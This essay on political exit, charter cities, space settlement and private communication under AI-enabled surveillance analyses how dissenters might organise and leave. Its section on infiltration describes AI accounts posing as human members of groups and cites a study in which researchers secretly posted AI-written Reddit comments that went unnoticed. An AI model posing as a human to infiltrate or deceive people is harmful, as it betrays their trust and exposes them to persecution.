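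Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagined a much stronger central government in Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard discovers empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to support itself. A common government, UniGov, bans wars between the islands and stops them from polluting one another. Each island decides how much outside information to admit, but every child takes a class from a UniGov teacher about the other communities and how to reach them. UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop someone from leaving. Anyone who wants to leave gets a free ticket from the nearest UniGov embassy, and the capital admits everybody.

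*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, asks who would serve in UniGov's army, who would control it and who would write the curriculum. Alexander describes no elections and no checks and balances, and the islanders pay taxes to a government in which they have no say. Some commenters fairly replied that he meant the archipelago as a model for thinking about real decisions, not as a constitution. But the model assumes that UniGov rules benevolently, and UniGov would be the most dangerous part of a real version.

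Alexander also argues that free movement would make communities less oppressive. He suggests that if workers could leave whenever they liked, their oppressors would soon have to make concessions to keep their factories staffed. This is Hirschman's threat of exit, and it would lose its force if factories no longer needed workers. Alexander has doubts too, because Americans can already move to another state, or to Canada if it admits them, and few do so for political reasons. Property, friends, family and jobs keep them where they are. That is weak evidence about persecuted minorities, though, since most Americans don't have moral disagreements with their neighbours serious enough to make them move.

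### A formal right and a usable one

A formal right to leave a group keeps others from stopping you by force, but the right is usable only if you could live tolerably afterwards. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin pressed this distinction in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (*Ethics*, 2002). In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry younger and learn from childhood to defer to men, so the members with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Okin also thought it unfair to make a woman choose between decent treatment and everyone she knows.

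Unequal ability to leave also affects those who stay. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Okin applied Hirschman's ideas to marriage and argued that the spouse who can leave more easily has more say. Similarly, if a sect's men could find work outside and its women could not, the elders would have more reason to listen to the men.

Baccarini and Perhat argue that a person is free to leave her community only if she knows of alternatives, can reach one and can live decently there. Their invented character, Meliha, hates the way her closed community treats women but doesn't know that anyone lives differently, so nobody needs to force her to stay. If she found out, she might still not survive the journey without help. Even if she did, she would have none of the skills she needed in a strange society, because her community never let her acquire them. She also needs honest information to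 judge her own situation. Baccarini and Perhat compare someone without it to a judge who condemns a person after an intelligence agency has hidden part of the evidence. The judge follows her best judgment, but the result reflects the agency's wishes.

Kukathas disagrees. He grants that leaving can be extremely costly, but "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom", as the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience* quotes him. An employer who raises your pay makes it more costly to resign but does you no wrong. Baccarini and Perhat reply that the community's own policies have made every alternative miserable, whereas the employer has only improved one option. Their reply seems right, and an example from Nozick's book supports it. He imagines a law that permits a group of people to hold a certain job but forbids everyone to teach them the skills, so the job is not really open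 to them.

Kukathas has a stronger argument, which is that a contented person may have an interest in not having his worldview challenged. Andrew Norton's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), a review of Kukathas's book, retells his example of a fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little beyond his village but has friends, skills and a religion that gives his life meaning. Baccarini and Perhat accept such a life if the fisherman chooses it. They want people who turn out to be unhappy to have the means to leave, and they would have a liberal state guarantee schooling and information for everyone. They concede that some groups could not then live entirely according to their own beliefs.

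Baccarini and Perhat also consider a proposal by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who keeps the archipelago but requires even theocratic communities to educate children well enough to leave. Otsuka admits that this duty could threaten such communities' survival. From this, they infer that the communities' leaders would evade the duty, and that only a central state with the power to intervene could enforce it. A right to leave that people can actually use therefore requires a stronger enforcer than a formal right does, which is a serious drawback in countries where the state is itself the danger.

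Lawful private behaviour can also make it hard to leave. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how members of a white association might refuse to deal with a Black family and ostracise any white person who did. Each member would be exercising ordinary freedom of association, but together they could produce something like apartheid, with no practical way out. AI could make such exclusion more thorough, for example if most employers and landlords relied on the same automated checks.

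AI might also help people like Meliha. A free tutor on a hidden phone could tell her about other ways of life and teach her the language of the place she hoped to reach. But her community could use AI to screen every message. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) imagines AI systems policing borders against foreign ideas, and states shaping their members' minds so that nobody wants to leave. Ramsahoye treats this as a design problem with no known solution. One aggressive culture may absorb communities that are too open, but communities that close themselves off for protection also trap their members and silence internal dissent. Ramsahoye hopes for selective protection but does not specify an arrangement that would achieve it.

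### Somewhere to arrive

Article 12 of the Covenant gives people a right to enter only their own country, and no general rule of international law obliges another state to admit them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to seek and enjoy asylum, but states have not accepted a general duty to grant it. The Refugee Convention of 1951 forbids states to return refugees to places where their life or freedom would be threatened for reasons such as religion or political opinion. This rule can help a persecuted dissenter who has already reached a border, but not one who can't get a visa to travel. It also doesn't cover people who are merely unhappy with how their society lives.

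States sometimes admit migrants for their labour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host state spends 12,000 dollars a year on each migrant's housing, food, healthcare and schooling. A migrant who earns 40,000 and pays 30% in tax covers this exactly. If AI takes over so much work that the migrant's labour has no market value, the host state loses the tax but still has the cost. Suppose too that the migrant's home country, like others, now pays every resident an income of 15,000 from the profits of automated industry. The migrant could use this to cover the host state's cost, but only if people keep the income when they leave.

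| Invented figures, dollars a year | Income lost on leaving | Portable income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the migrant brings | 0 | 15,000 |
| Cost of supporting the migrant | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Who pays | The host | The migrant, with 3,000 left over |
| For 100,000 migrants | Host pays 1.2 billion | Migrants have 300 million left over |

If migrants bring a portable income, the host has no financial reason to refuse them. It might still refuse out of fear for its culture or its elections, but admitting migrants who pay their own way is easier to defend politically. Without that income, even a sympathetic host would have to limit numbers, so people could be free to leave but have nowhere to go.

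The home government's incentives change too, because it loses a taxpayer when a worker leaves but saves 15,000 when someone who lives on the state's 15,000 leaves and the payment stops. A ruler might then push awkward people out, much as Hirschman's Latin American rulers did, towards countries that don't want to support them. If the payments continue abroad, the ruler saves nothing and is financing exiled critics, so will be tempted to stop paying. Emigrants can therefore rely on the home government's promise of portable income only if they trust it to keep paying its critics.

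Giving each person an asset would be more secure than promising them an income. At a real return of 4%, an annual income of $15,000 requires $375,000 in capital, or $37.5 billion for 100,000 people. Trustees in several countries could hold the capital so that no single government could seize it all. The sum is large, and today's governments would have to hand it over while they still needed their citizens' cooperation. The asset would also help people who stay, because they would have less to fear from speaking out if their income didn't depend on their government.

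### Founding somewhere new

People who find that no country suits them might prefer to found their own community. The philosopher William MacAskill brought this idea into longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he calls for a "morally exploratory world", which keeps its options open so that no single set of values takes over too early. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he groups this proposal with Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago as possible forms of viatopia, his name for a society well placed to reach a good future. The core idea, as he describes it, is that free individual choice leads the best societies to win out over time.

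*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, quotes MacAskill's suggestions of political experiments, free speech, and international norms or laws to stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating its market. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values.

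These norms would also need an enforcer. Hanson objects that any body strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself become the dominant power, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this danger. Hanson guesses that values would converge faster under such a regulator than without one, partly because he doubts that one AI-equipped power could take over the world and keep its values fixed. Someone who finds such a takeover likely has more reason to accept the regulator's risks. Once AI did most of the work, a small country with a great many machines could dominate a large one, so a limit on population would not achieve much. The limit would have to apply to something like computing power.

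MacAskill's practical example is the charter city, a new settlement with different laws from the country around it. Quillette's *the problem with longtermism* (2022) calls suggestions like this "extremely quixotic". Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) notes that the only political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's creation of charter cities in China, and that he passes over the massacre at Tiananmen Square. The objection has force because China's central government chose which economic rules to relax in places such as Shenzhen, and the Communist Party kept political control there. People with an unpopular moral view could not have founded their own community under those terms.

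Honduras offers a more independent example. In 2012 its Supreme Court struck down the country's first law on charter cities. That December Congress dismissed four judges of the court's constitutional chamber, and in 2013 it passed a revised scheme that let zones write much of their own regulation, set their own taxes and settle disputes outside the ordinary courts. Honduras Próspera, an American company, began building the zone of Próspera on the island of Roatán. Residents of the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock feared losing their land. Congress unanimously repealed the scheme in April 2022, under a new president, Xiomara Castro.

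The company says it was guaranteed fifty years of legal stability. In December 2022 it filed a claim against Honduras for about 10.8 billion dollars, roughly a third of the country's annual output, before an investment tribunal under a trade agreement between the United States, Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the beginning. In February 2025 the tribunal allowed the claim to proceed, deciding that the company did not first have to exhaust the Honduran courts. Nasry Asfura, whose party had created the zones, won the presidential election of November 2025.

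Próspera, a business venture rather than a refuge for moral dissenters, shows how charter cities can fail. One Congress created it, and another abolished its legal basis nine years later. Its remaining protection came from a treaty with a more powerful country and from what it would cost the government to lose a very large lawsuit. These give an investor something to bargain with, but a religious community on the same land, with no investment to value, would have had little to claim. Neighboring villagers also had reason to complain, since other people's right to found a community had changed the rules next door without the villagers' agreement.

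AI could make new communities easier to found. Critics of the archipelago point out that a self-sufficient community has to be fairly large, and that people may stay in an oppressive one for the goods it produces. With capable machines, a few dozen people might be able to provide their own food, housing and medical care. They would still need land, and existing states own nearly all of it.

### Exit under a dominant power

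These arrangements pass the power test only if there is somewhere beyond the ruler's reach. People can use the treaty right to leave only if their ruler consents. East Germany ratified the treaty in 1973 and still kept most of its citizens from leaving until 1989. Charter cities also need the ruler's consent, unless a foreign power is willing to defend them.

Under Nozick's authority and Alexander's UniGov, communities have some protection at first, because they pay for the common army and supply its soldiers, and could together refuse to do so. If the army consisted of machines that UniGov owned, a refusal would achieve little, and the right to leave would depend on UniGov's goodwill. Kukathas's archipelago needs several rival communities of similar strength but has no means of keeping them that way. Portable income also needs rivals, since someone has to hold the money and someone has to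 admit the migrant. If one power ruled everywhere, migrants could use the money to move to another town but would still live under the same ruler.

Such a ruler might still let people leave and live as they pleased in some remote valley. It wouldn't need their labour, and with cheap surveillance it would have little reason to fear them. But they would still be subject to its power, like Pettit's slave with a generous master.

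### Space settlement

If a single power controlled the Earth, space might still offer a place too far away for it to control. Alexander admits that the real world lacks his archipelago's big advantage, a vast unsettled frontier, and space is the obvious candidate for one. A ruler on Earth could not supervise a settlement around another star, because an order would take years to arrive and an expedition would take longer. If the settlement could also defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need, a condition called defence-dominance, its members might live by their own values for as long as they liked.

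Under current law, dissenters who settled on Mars would remain subject to the government they had left. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space and makes each state responsible for authorising and supervising its private citizens' activities there. The state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over the people aboard, even on another planet.

The main difficulty for settlers in space could be that others got there first. Forethought estimates that the energy the sun gives off in minutes or hours could send small probes at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. The probes could carry an AI system and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. So space could be divided up soon after a rapid advance in AI, perhaps before most people had noticed that it mattered.

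If star systems are easy to defend, whoever receives them can keep them indefinitely. Under a rule of "finders keepers", they would go to the groups that were most powerful when settlement began. An auction would give them to the richest. Officials could instead allocate them by a principle of fairness, but any mistake in the principle would last. Later trade or gifts could change the distribution, though Forethought expects the first division to strongly shape the final one. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports a similar worry from MacAskill's book, that the first settlers' laws and power could determine who may use other worlds. A movement whose moral objections arose only after the division would find no unclaimed place to settle.

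One remedy would be to leave a share of star systems unclaimed, for communities that don't yet exist. A guardian would have to keep everyone else out of the reserve for a very long time, which is another instance of MacAskill's lock-in paradox. The guardian would be easier to trust if its only power were to refuse early claims, and if several independent groups had to agree before it released any systems. That arrangement would pass the power test only while those groups stayed independent.

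Distance would also keep outsiders from helping people inside these communities. A girl born into a sealed settlement forty light years away could not reach an embassy, and her call for help would take forty years to reach another community. Ramsahoye expects interstellar distances to let local values, good or bad, persist for thousands of years. Space could therefore satisfy the strictest grade of the power test for the adults who leave, provided that nobody stops them from launching, but give their children no exit. Founders could lessen the problem by settling several communities in each star system, so that a child who wanted to leave had one nearby to go to. They would have to want to do this before they left, because nobody could make them do it afterwards.

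## Private communication and association

Most dissenters stay where they are and try to change the minds of the people around them. To do that, they need to talk to one another before they are ready to face everyone else. The organisers of the 1792 petitions kept their plan from the slave traders' lobby in this way. Sealed letters helped them, but so did the cost of opening, reading and comparing everybody's post, which would have taken far more clerks than the government employed. AI systems can do that work cheaply. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) therefore recommends hard-to-censor tools for communication and planning that would work even against advanced AI surveillance. Many of the parts already exist, and each hides something different:

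| Tool | What it hides | From whom | What remains visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-to-end encryption | What a message says | The service that carries it, and anyone tapping the line | Who wrote to whom, when and how much |
| Onion routing | Whom or what a user contacts | The internet provider, and any single relay | Timing, to someone who can watch both ends |
| Mix network | Who writes to whom, including the timing | Someone watching the whole network, if at least one mix is honest | Who is using the network |
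| Secret ballot | How each person voted | Everyone, including the counters | Who voted, and the totals |
| Zero-knowledge credential | Everything about the holder except one fact | Whoever checks the credential | That one fact |

### Fifty people and a month

Suppose fifty people in a city of a million come to think that killing animals for food is wrong, and their government has begun to treat campaigns against it as extremism. They want to collect testimony from slaughterhouse workers, publish it on day 30, and open a petition in twenty towns at the same time. The police don't yet know who they are.

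In the first week, the fifty members set up a group chat with end-to-end encryption, so only their devices can read the messages. Each phone generates a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key, which it gives to the service. Two phones can each combine their own private key with the other's public key to get the same secret, which the service can't work out from the public keys alone. The phones use this secret to encrypt their messages. Apps such as Signal also keep replacing the keys and deleting old ones, so a thief who steals today's key can't read messages recorded last month. A dishonest service could still hand out false public keys and read messages as it relays them. Members can detect this by comparing codes in person, but fifty people make 1,225 pairs, and they will probably check only a few.

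Police who seize and unlock a phone can read its messages despite encryption. If each member of a 50-person group has a 2% chance of losing a phone to the police during a month, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Messages that delete themselves after a day limit the exposure to one day's conversation, though the police may still find the list of members.

An AI assistant on a phone or computer is a more serious leak, because it can expose a group's chats without anyone being arrested. In 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that photographs a Windows user's screen every few seconds so that AI can search the pictures later. After criticism, Microsoft encrypted the stored pictures and made the feature optional, and in 2025 Signal changed its Windows app to block the screenshots. Recall keeps its pictures on the user's own machine, but an assistant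 that sent the screen to a company's servers would give the company the text of every chat displayed, even encrypted ones, because the screen shows them in readable form. If one person in ten leaves such an assistant running, the chance that nobody in a randomly chosen group of fifty does is about 0.5%.

### Who talks to whom

Police may not need to read a group's messages to find its members, because the operator of an encrypted chat service may still see that fifty accounts exchange messages every evening. Tor, the best-known onion-routing network, wraps traffic in three layers of encryption and sends it through three volunteers' computers, each of which removes one layer. The first computer has the sender's address but not the destination, and the last has the destination but not the sender's address. Someone who can watch the traffic at both ends can still link the sender to the destination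 by timing.

Mix networks, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1981, hide who is writing to whom. Each computer in the network collects a batch of messages, removes a layer of encryption from each, shuffles them and sends them on together. If a batch contains 1,000 messages of equal size, an observer trying to follow one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right. But an observer who compares many batches can notice that two people always appear together, so users also have to send dummy messages at random times. The dummy messages use bandwidth, and batching delays delivery. A dissenting group can accept a delay of several hours when it is planning a petition, but not during a demonstration.

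Anonymity networks need many users to hide any one of them. In 2013 the FBI traced hoax bomb threats sent through Tor to a Harvard student, partly because the university's records showed that he had used Tor on its network shortly before. If only a few hundred people in a city use such tools, the police can start with a list of those people.

Phones and bank cards also leave records that the group's messaging app can't affect. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone locations for 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. In 2015 he and others found that four purchases did the same for 90% of 1.1 million card users. These results show how easily someone who knows a little about a person can find the rest of that person's record, but not that the record would reveal a political group.

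Regular meetings could reveal a group's members through phone location records. Suppose fifty members meet in a hall on four evenings, and on any evening about 200 of the city's million people happen to pass nearby. Someone with no reason to be there has a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing on a given evening and almost no chance of passing on all four. The police would have a short list of the members, the caretaker and a few neighbours. Members could leave their phones at home, but fifty phones lying still at the same hours each week would also form a pattern. A detective would need some reason to look for it, whereas an AI system could routinely search everyone's records for such patterns.

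### A vote and some new members

British voters declared their choices in public until 1872, so a landlord could punish a tenant who voted against his wishes. In a secret ballot, voters mark identical papers in private and put them in one box. This also prevents voters from proving how they voted, which makes buying votes pointless. Online votes can use encryption to separate the voter from the vote, but nothing stops someone from standing over a voter at home. Estonia lets people vote again and counts only the last vote.

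The ballot hides members' opinions from one another, but not who belongs to the group. It would also protect infiltrators. Suppose that eight of the fifty accounts belong to the police and that the 42 real members favour publishing by 23 to 19. If all eight infiltrators vote to wait, publication loses by 27 to 23, and nobody can tell who swung the vote.

Infiltrating groups used to take many people. Placing eight police agents in a group of fifty would have been remarkably expensive, and in 1989 the East German secret police had about 189,000 informers in a population of roughly 16 million, or one for every 87 people. An AI system can join any number of online groups, remember what every member has said and offer to help with the boring jobs. Some evidence suggests that people would not notice. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written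 comments under invented identities in a Reddit debating forum, and reported that users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written them. But passing as human in short comments to strangers is easier than doing so through a month of friendship, and a group of dissenters would be looking for informers.

Zero-knowledge credentials could keep out AI accounts that have no real person behind them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes the following use for it:

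1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has no credential yet.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. To join a forum, the phone proves that it holds a signed secret, and computes a pseudonym from the secret and the forum's name.
4. The forum learns that a real person is behind the pseudonym. A second attempt by the same person would produce the same pseudonym, so the forum can reject it.

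Two forums can't link a person's pseudonyms, and the issuer can't tell which forums its applicants join. The same method could stop false names from flooding the group's petition. But police officers have real credentials too, and the police could buy or borrow more. An issuer can also refuse credentials to people the government dislikes or create thousands for people who don't exist. A credential proves that an account has a person behind it, but the fifty also need to know whether that person is on their side.

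The older defence against infiltration is for existing members to vouch for new ones they have met. British Quakers could do this because members of their sect knew one another. Meeting in person keeps out an AI infiltrator that has no body, but it also creates location records that can expose the group. A group of fifty could reduce both risks by splitting into cells of five, with one person from each cell meeting those from the others. One infiltrator or one seized phone would then expose fewer people, but decisions would be slower and the cells would trust each other less.

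### Using AI without being read

In the fourth week the group has 300 pages of testimony to translate, check for names that might identify workers, and turn into leaflets. An AI model could do most of this in an afternoon, but a company's ordinary chatbot would receive the testimony in readable form, so the group needs a way to keep it private.

A dissenting group could run a model on its own computer. This requires memory roughly equal to the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at four bits each needs about 4 gigabytes, which a recent laptop can hold. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about 9,500 dollars, or 190 dollars per person for a group of fifty. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 into 2026 as data centres bought up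 the supply. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card were less than a year behind the best ones. Models that far behind are good enough for translation. The dissenting group would also depend on developers continuing to publish the parameters of capable models, and on nobody seizing the computer.

A second option is a server whose owner cannot read the data it processes. Apple launched such a service in 2024 and WhatsApp in 2025. The server's processor holds its own key and signs a statement of which software it is running. The user's phone checks the statement and encrypts the request to that key, and the processor decrypts it only within protected memory. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, this protection slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. However, users must trust the chip's maker and whoever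 guards the building. In October 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from the latest protected processors by tapping the memory connections with equipment costing under 1,000 dollars. They needed physical access, which a government could get by entering the data centre.

The third option, fully homomorphic encryption, requires no trust in the server, which computes directly on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can open. But this is slow. THOR, a 2024 system, took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run 128 word-pieces through BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. The same computation on unencrypted text takes milliseconds. Later systems are faster, but the fifty could not have processed 300 pages with a modern model this way in 2025 or 2026. A local model is probably their best choice.

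### The law on message scanning in the EU

In a democracy, the group could also rely on the law. EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so email and chat companies that want to search them for images of child sexual abuse need an exemption. A temporary exemption expired on 3 April 2026. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) records that member states adopted a new exemption on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining.

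Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), companies may choose to scan messages, but only to detect, remove and report child sexual abuse. They typically compare a digital fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, with those of known abuse images. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what a message is about. A person must confirm any suspected new image or attempt to groom a child before the company reports it. Companies must publish their error rates.

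The exemption doesn't cover messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, the words "will be" exclude client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it. The previous exemption allowed such scanning. So a company can't use the new exemption to search the fifty dissenters' encrypted chat, even on their own phones.

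These rules end on 3 April 2028, and some governments want different ones. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France expressed "serious concern" about the exclusion of encrypted messages and asked lawmakers not to pre-empt an expert group due to propose a technological roadmap on encryption in November.

The EU has been negotiating a permanent law since May 2022. The European Commission's first draft included scanning encrypted messages on the device, but both the Parliament and the member states have since rejected that. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reported in June that they still disagreed about who should be scanned. The member states want to let services choose to scan all their users, while the Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung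 offenbar tricksen*, the Parliament's negotiators were still insisting on 26 November that any search target individual users, have a judge's approval and look only for known material. The Irish presidency of the Council hoped to finish on 8 December. According to a leaked German document, it was considering bypassing the negotiators and approaching the leaders of the Parliament's political groups, though the presidency denied having contacted them.

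### The law on encrypted backups in the UK

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Office can serve a company with a technical capability notice, which Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, describes as a secret order to change a service so that the authorities can use their investigatory powers. In February 2025, after Apple reportedly received such a notice, it stopped offering new UK users Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's cloud storage only on the user's own devices. Without it, as IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains, Apple holds the keys to a user's backups, photos and notes and can hand over their contents in response to a valid legal request. iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted in the UK, but by default an iCloud backup includes the key to messages stored in iCloud, so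 one participant who uses Apple's ordinary backup could expose a whole iMessage conversation.

For a long time the government would not admit that the notice existed. The BBC, nine other media organisations and five members of the US Congress wrote to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to oppose secret proceedings in Apple's challenge to it. The tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) then allowed only the bare details of the case to become public. *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner's decision of 5 February, allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny that it held any information about the matter.

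On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government had not shown that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security, and confirmed it in the judgment. According to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the notice's content is still secret, and the tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. The same summary cites reports that the UK had withdrawn an earlier notice and that the current one applied only to the UK. Apple has told existing UK users that they will have to turn Advanced Data Protection off, but had set no deadline by the day of the ruling.

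A government spokesperson defended the notice by saying that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The argument has some force, since Apple's executives aren't accountable to voters. But for most of this dispute voters could not confirm that the notice existed, and judges still haven't ruled on its legality almost two years after the first reports.

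### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to worry about private communication that doesn't depend on governments being bad. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people in any large population would want to use such a weapon, and punishing them afterwards would be useless. AI could also help small groups make dangerous things, such as engineered viruses.

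Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. If anyone could make a weapon capable of such devastation, he thinks the remedy might be extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrive and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. He estimated that such a system would cost about 1% of world output. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he warns that it could help a despotic regime entrench itself.

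People who accept all this can still disagree about whether to build the system because they weigh the two dangers differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that universal surveillance would remove a 10% risk of devastation and add a 20% risk of permanent tyranny. It would be worthwhile only if permanent tyranny were less than half as bad as devastation. People have reason to reject the system if they think that AI makes tyranny more likely or that tyranny would lock in a grave moral error, and reason to accept it if they think that anyone will soon be able to start a pandemic.

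Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, makes a related objection in *d/acc* (2025), arguing that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His example is the disputed claim that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic. Freedom tags would not restrain the officials who ran them unless those officials wore tags too and somebody else watched their recordings.

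### Checks that reveal one fact

Another reply is that some checks reveal only whether something dangerous is present. A dog trained to find explosives tells a guard whether a suitcase contains a bomb, without revealing what else is in it.

In a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check like this for nuclear weapons, which would let an inspector confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning how it was built. The inspector fires neutrons through the warhead at a row of detectors. The host country has secretly preloaded each detector with the difference between a fixed total and the count that a genuine warhead should produce. If a detector should register 300 neutrons and the total is 1,000, the host preloads 700. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up reading about 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. If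 it is fake, some readings differ from that total. To stop the host from cheating, the inspector chooses at random which preloaded detectors to use on the warhead and which to use on a reference warhead already known to be genuine.

Similar methods could help prevent pandemics, and they would not have exposed the fifty dissenters. SecureDNA, a free screening service, checks orders to DNA manufacturers against a list of dangerous sequences while keeping the orders encrypted. Buterin imagines thousands of people contributing readings from pocket air testers, with zero-knowledge proofs and added statistical noise to prevent other uses of the data.

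These checks work because the dangerous thing is physical, a fixed test can recognise it, and in the DNA and warhead cases it passes through a few places where someone can apply the test. Bostrom's homemade bomb is physical but has neither of the other features. To detect it, a machine would have to watch everyone's kitchen and understand what people were doing there. Even if the machine reported only one fact, it would have to take in everything else, and whoever controlled its software could later change what it reported. If it misjudged one person in a million each day, it would raise about 8,000 false alarms a day worldwide, and an officer would have to look into each of those homes.

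Apple ran into the same problem on phones in 2021, when it announced a system to compare photos with hashes of known abuse images before they reached its cloud storage. The system would hide the result of each comparison from both the phone and Apple, and Apple could open the matching pictures only after about thirty matches. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing program from iPhones and produced two different pictures with the same hash. A group of security experts argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that client-side scanning could search for whatever the authorities added to the list. Nobody can tell from a hash whether it stands for an abuse image or a dissenter's leaflet. Apple had tried to address this by using only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations under at least two governments. It abandoned the plan in 2022.

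Cryptography can guarantee that an official learns only the answer to a particular question, but somebody still has to choose the questions. Answers to narrow questions can also be combined to identify people. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out any one person from a population of 8 billion, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. So the reply works well for pathogens, warheads and other dangers that a public, rarely changed test can catch. It doesn't solve Bostrom's hardest case, and nobody knows whether that case will arise.

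### How private communication fares under concentrated power

In the earlier example of a ruler and two groups, the threatened group needed much better odds to resist when the police could identify and punish everyone who took part. Private communication makes participants harder to identify and punish, and it lets the groups agree on a day to resist.

Of the protections for private communication, end-to-end encryption comes closest to withstanding a dominant power. A ruler who controls every cable can't read a properly encrypted message in transit, no matter how many AI systems try to break the encryption. But such a ruler would also control phone makers, and could order them to install an assistant that reads every screen. In practice, encryption therefore depends on several rival powers, including device makers that the ruler doesn't control and programmers abroad who can publish trustworthy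 software. A local AI model depends on them too, because someone has to make the hardware it runs on.

Onion routing and mix networks need independent relay operators. If one power runs all the relays, or monitors all traffic entering and leaving Tor, users lose their anonymity. The volunteers who run relays can protect dissenters only while some of them live outside the ruler's control. Checks that reveal a single fact also need independent parties, several of whom must agree before anyone can change what the check looks for. Apple's requirement of lists from at least two governments would have given little protection if one of those governments had controlled the other.

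Zero-knowledge credentials need the consent of whoever issues them, unless people can choose among several issuers, and a public secret ballot needs the consent of whoever counts it and acts on the result. A ruler can also win a frightened population's consent to surveillance by promising to stop the next pandemic, then keep the surveillance after the danger has passed. One safeguard is to make permission for surveillance temporary, though this helps only while the legislature can still refuse to renew it. The EU's exemption for message scanning, for example, lapses on 3 April 2028 unless legislators renew it. The previous exemption lapsed in April 2026, and lawmakers adopted a narrower one within four months.

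## Decentralized and defensive technology

Encryption is very easy for a small group to use and very hard for the police to break. Vitalik Buterin wants protection to be this easy, and attack this hard, in medicine, energy, computing and public debate as well. He named the programme d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in a second essay in January 2025. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

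### What each "d" requires

A defensive technology makes protecting something easier relative to attacking it. A decentralized one does this without giving its supplier control over the people it protects. "Democratic" adds that no small elite should decide for everyone else what is true or good. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies ahead of others. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that this is not simply a call to stop, slow down or go faster.

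A technology can be defensive without being decentralized. Starlink's satellite internet kept Ukrainian forces connected after Russia invaded in 2022, but Elon Musk, whose company runs the satellites, refused a request that year to extend coverage for an attack near Crimea. Medieval castles were also defensive but centrally controlled. A castle could hold off a king for months, but only a lord could afford one, and he could also use it against his own peasants.

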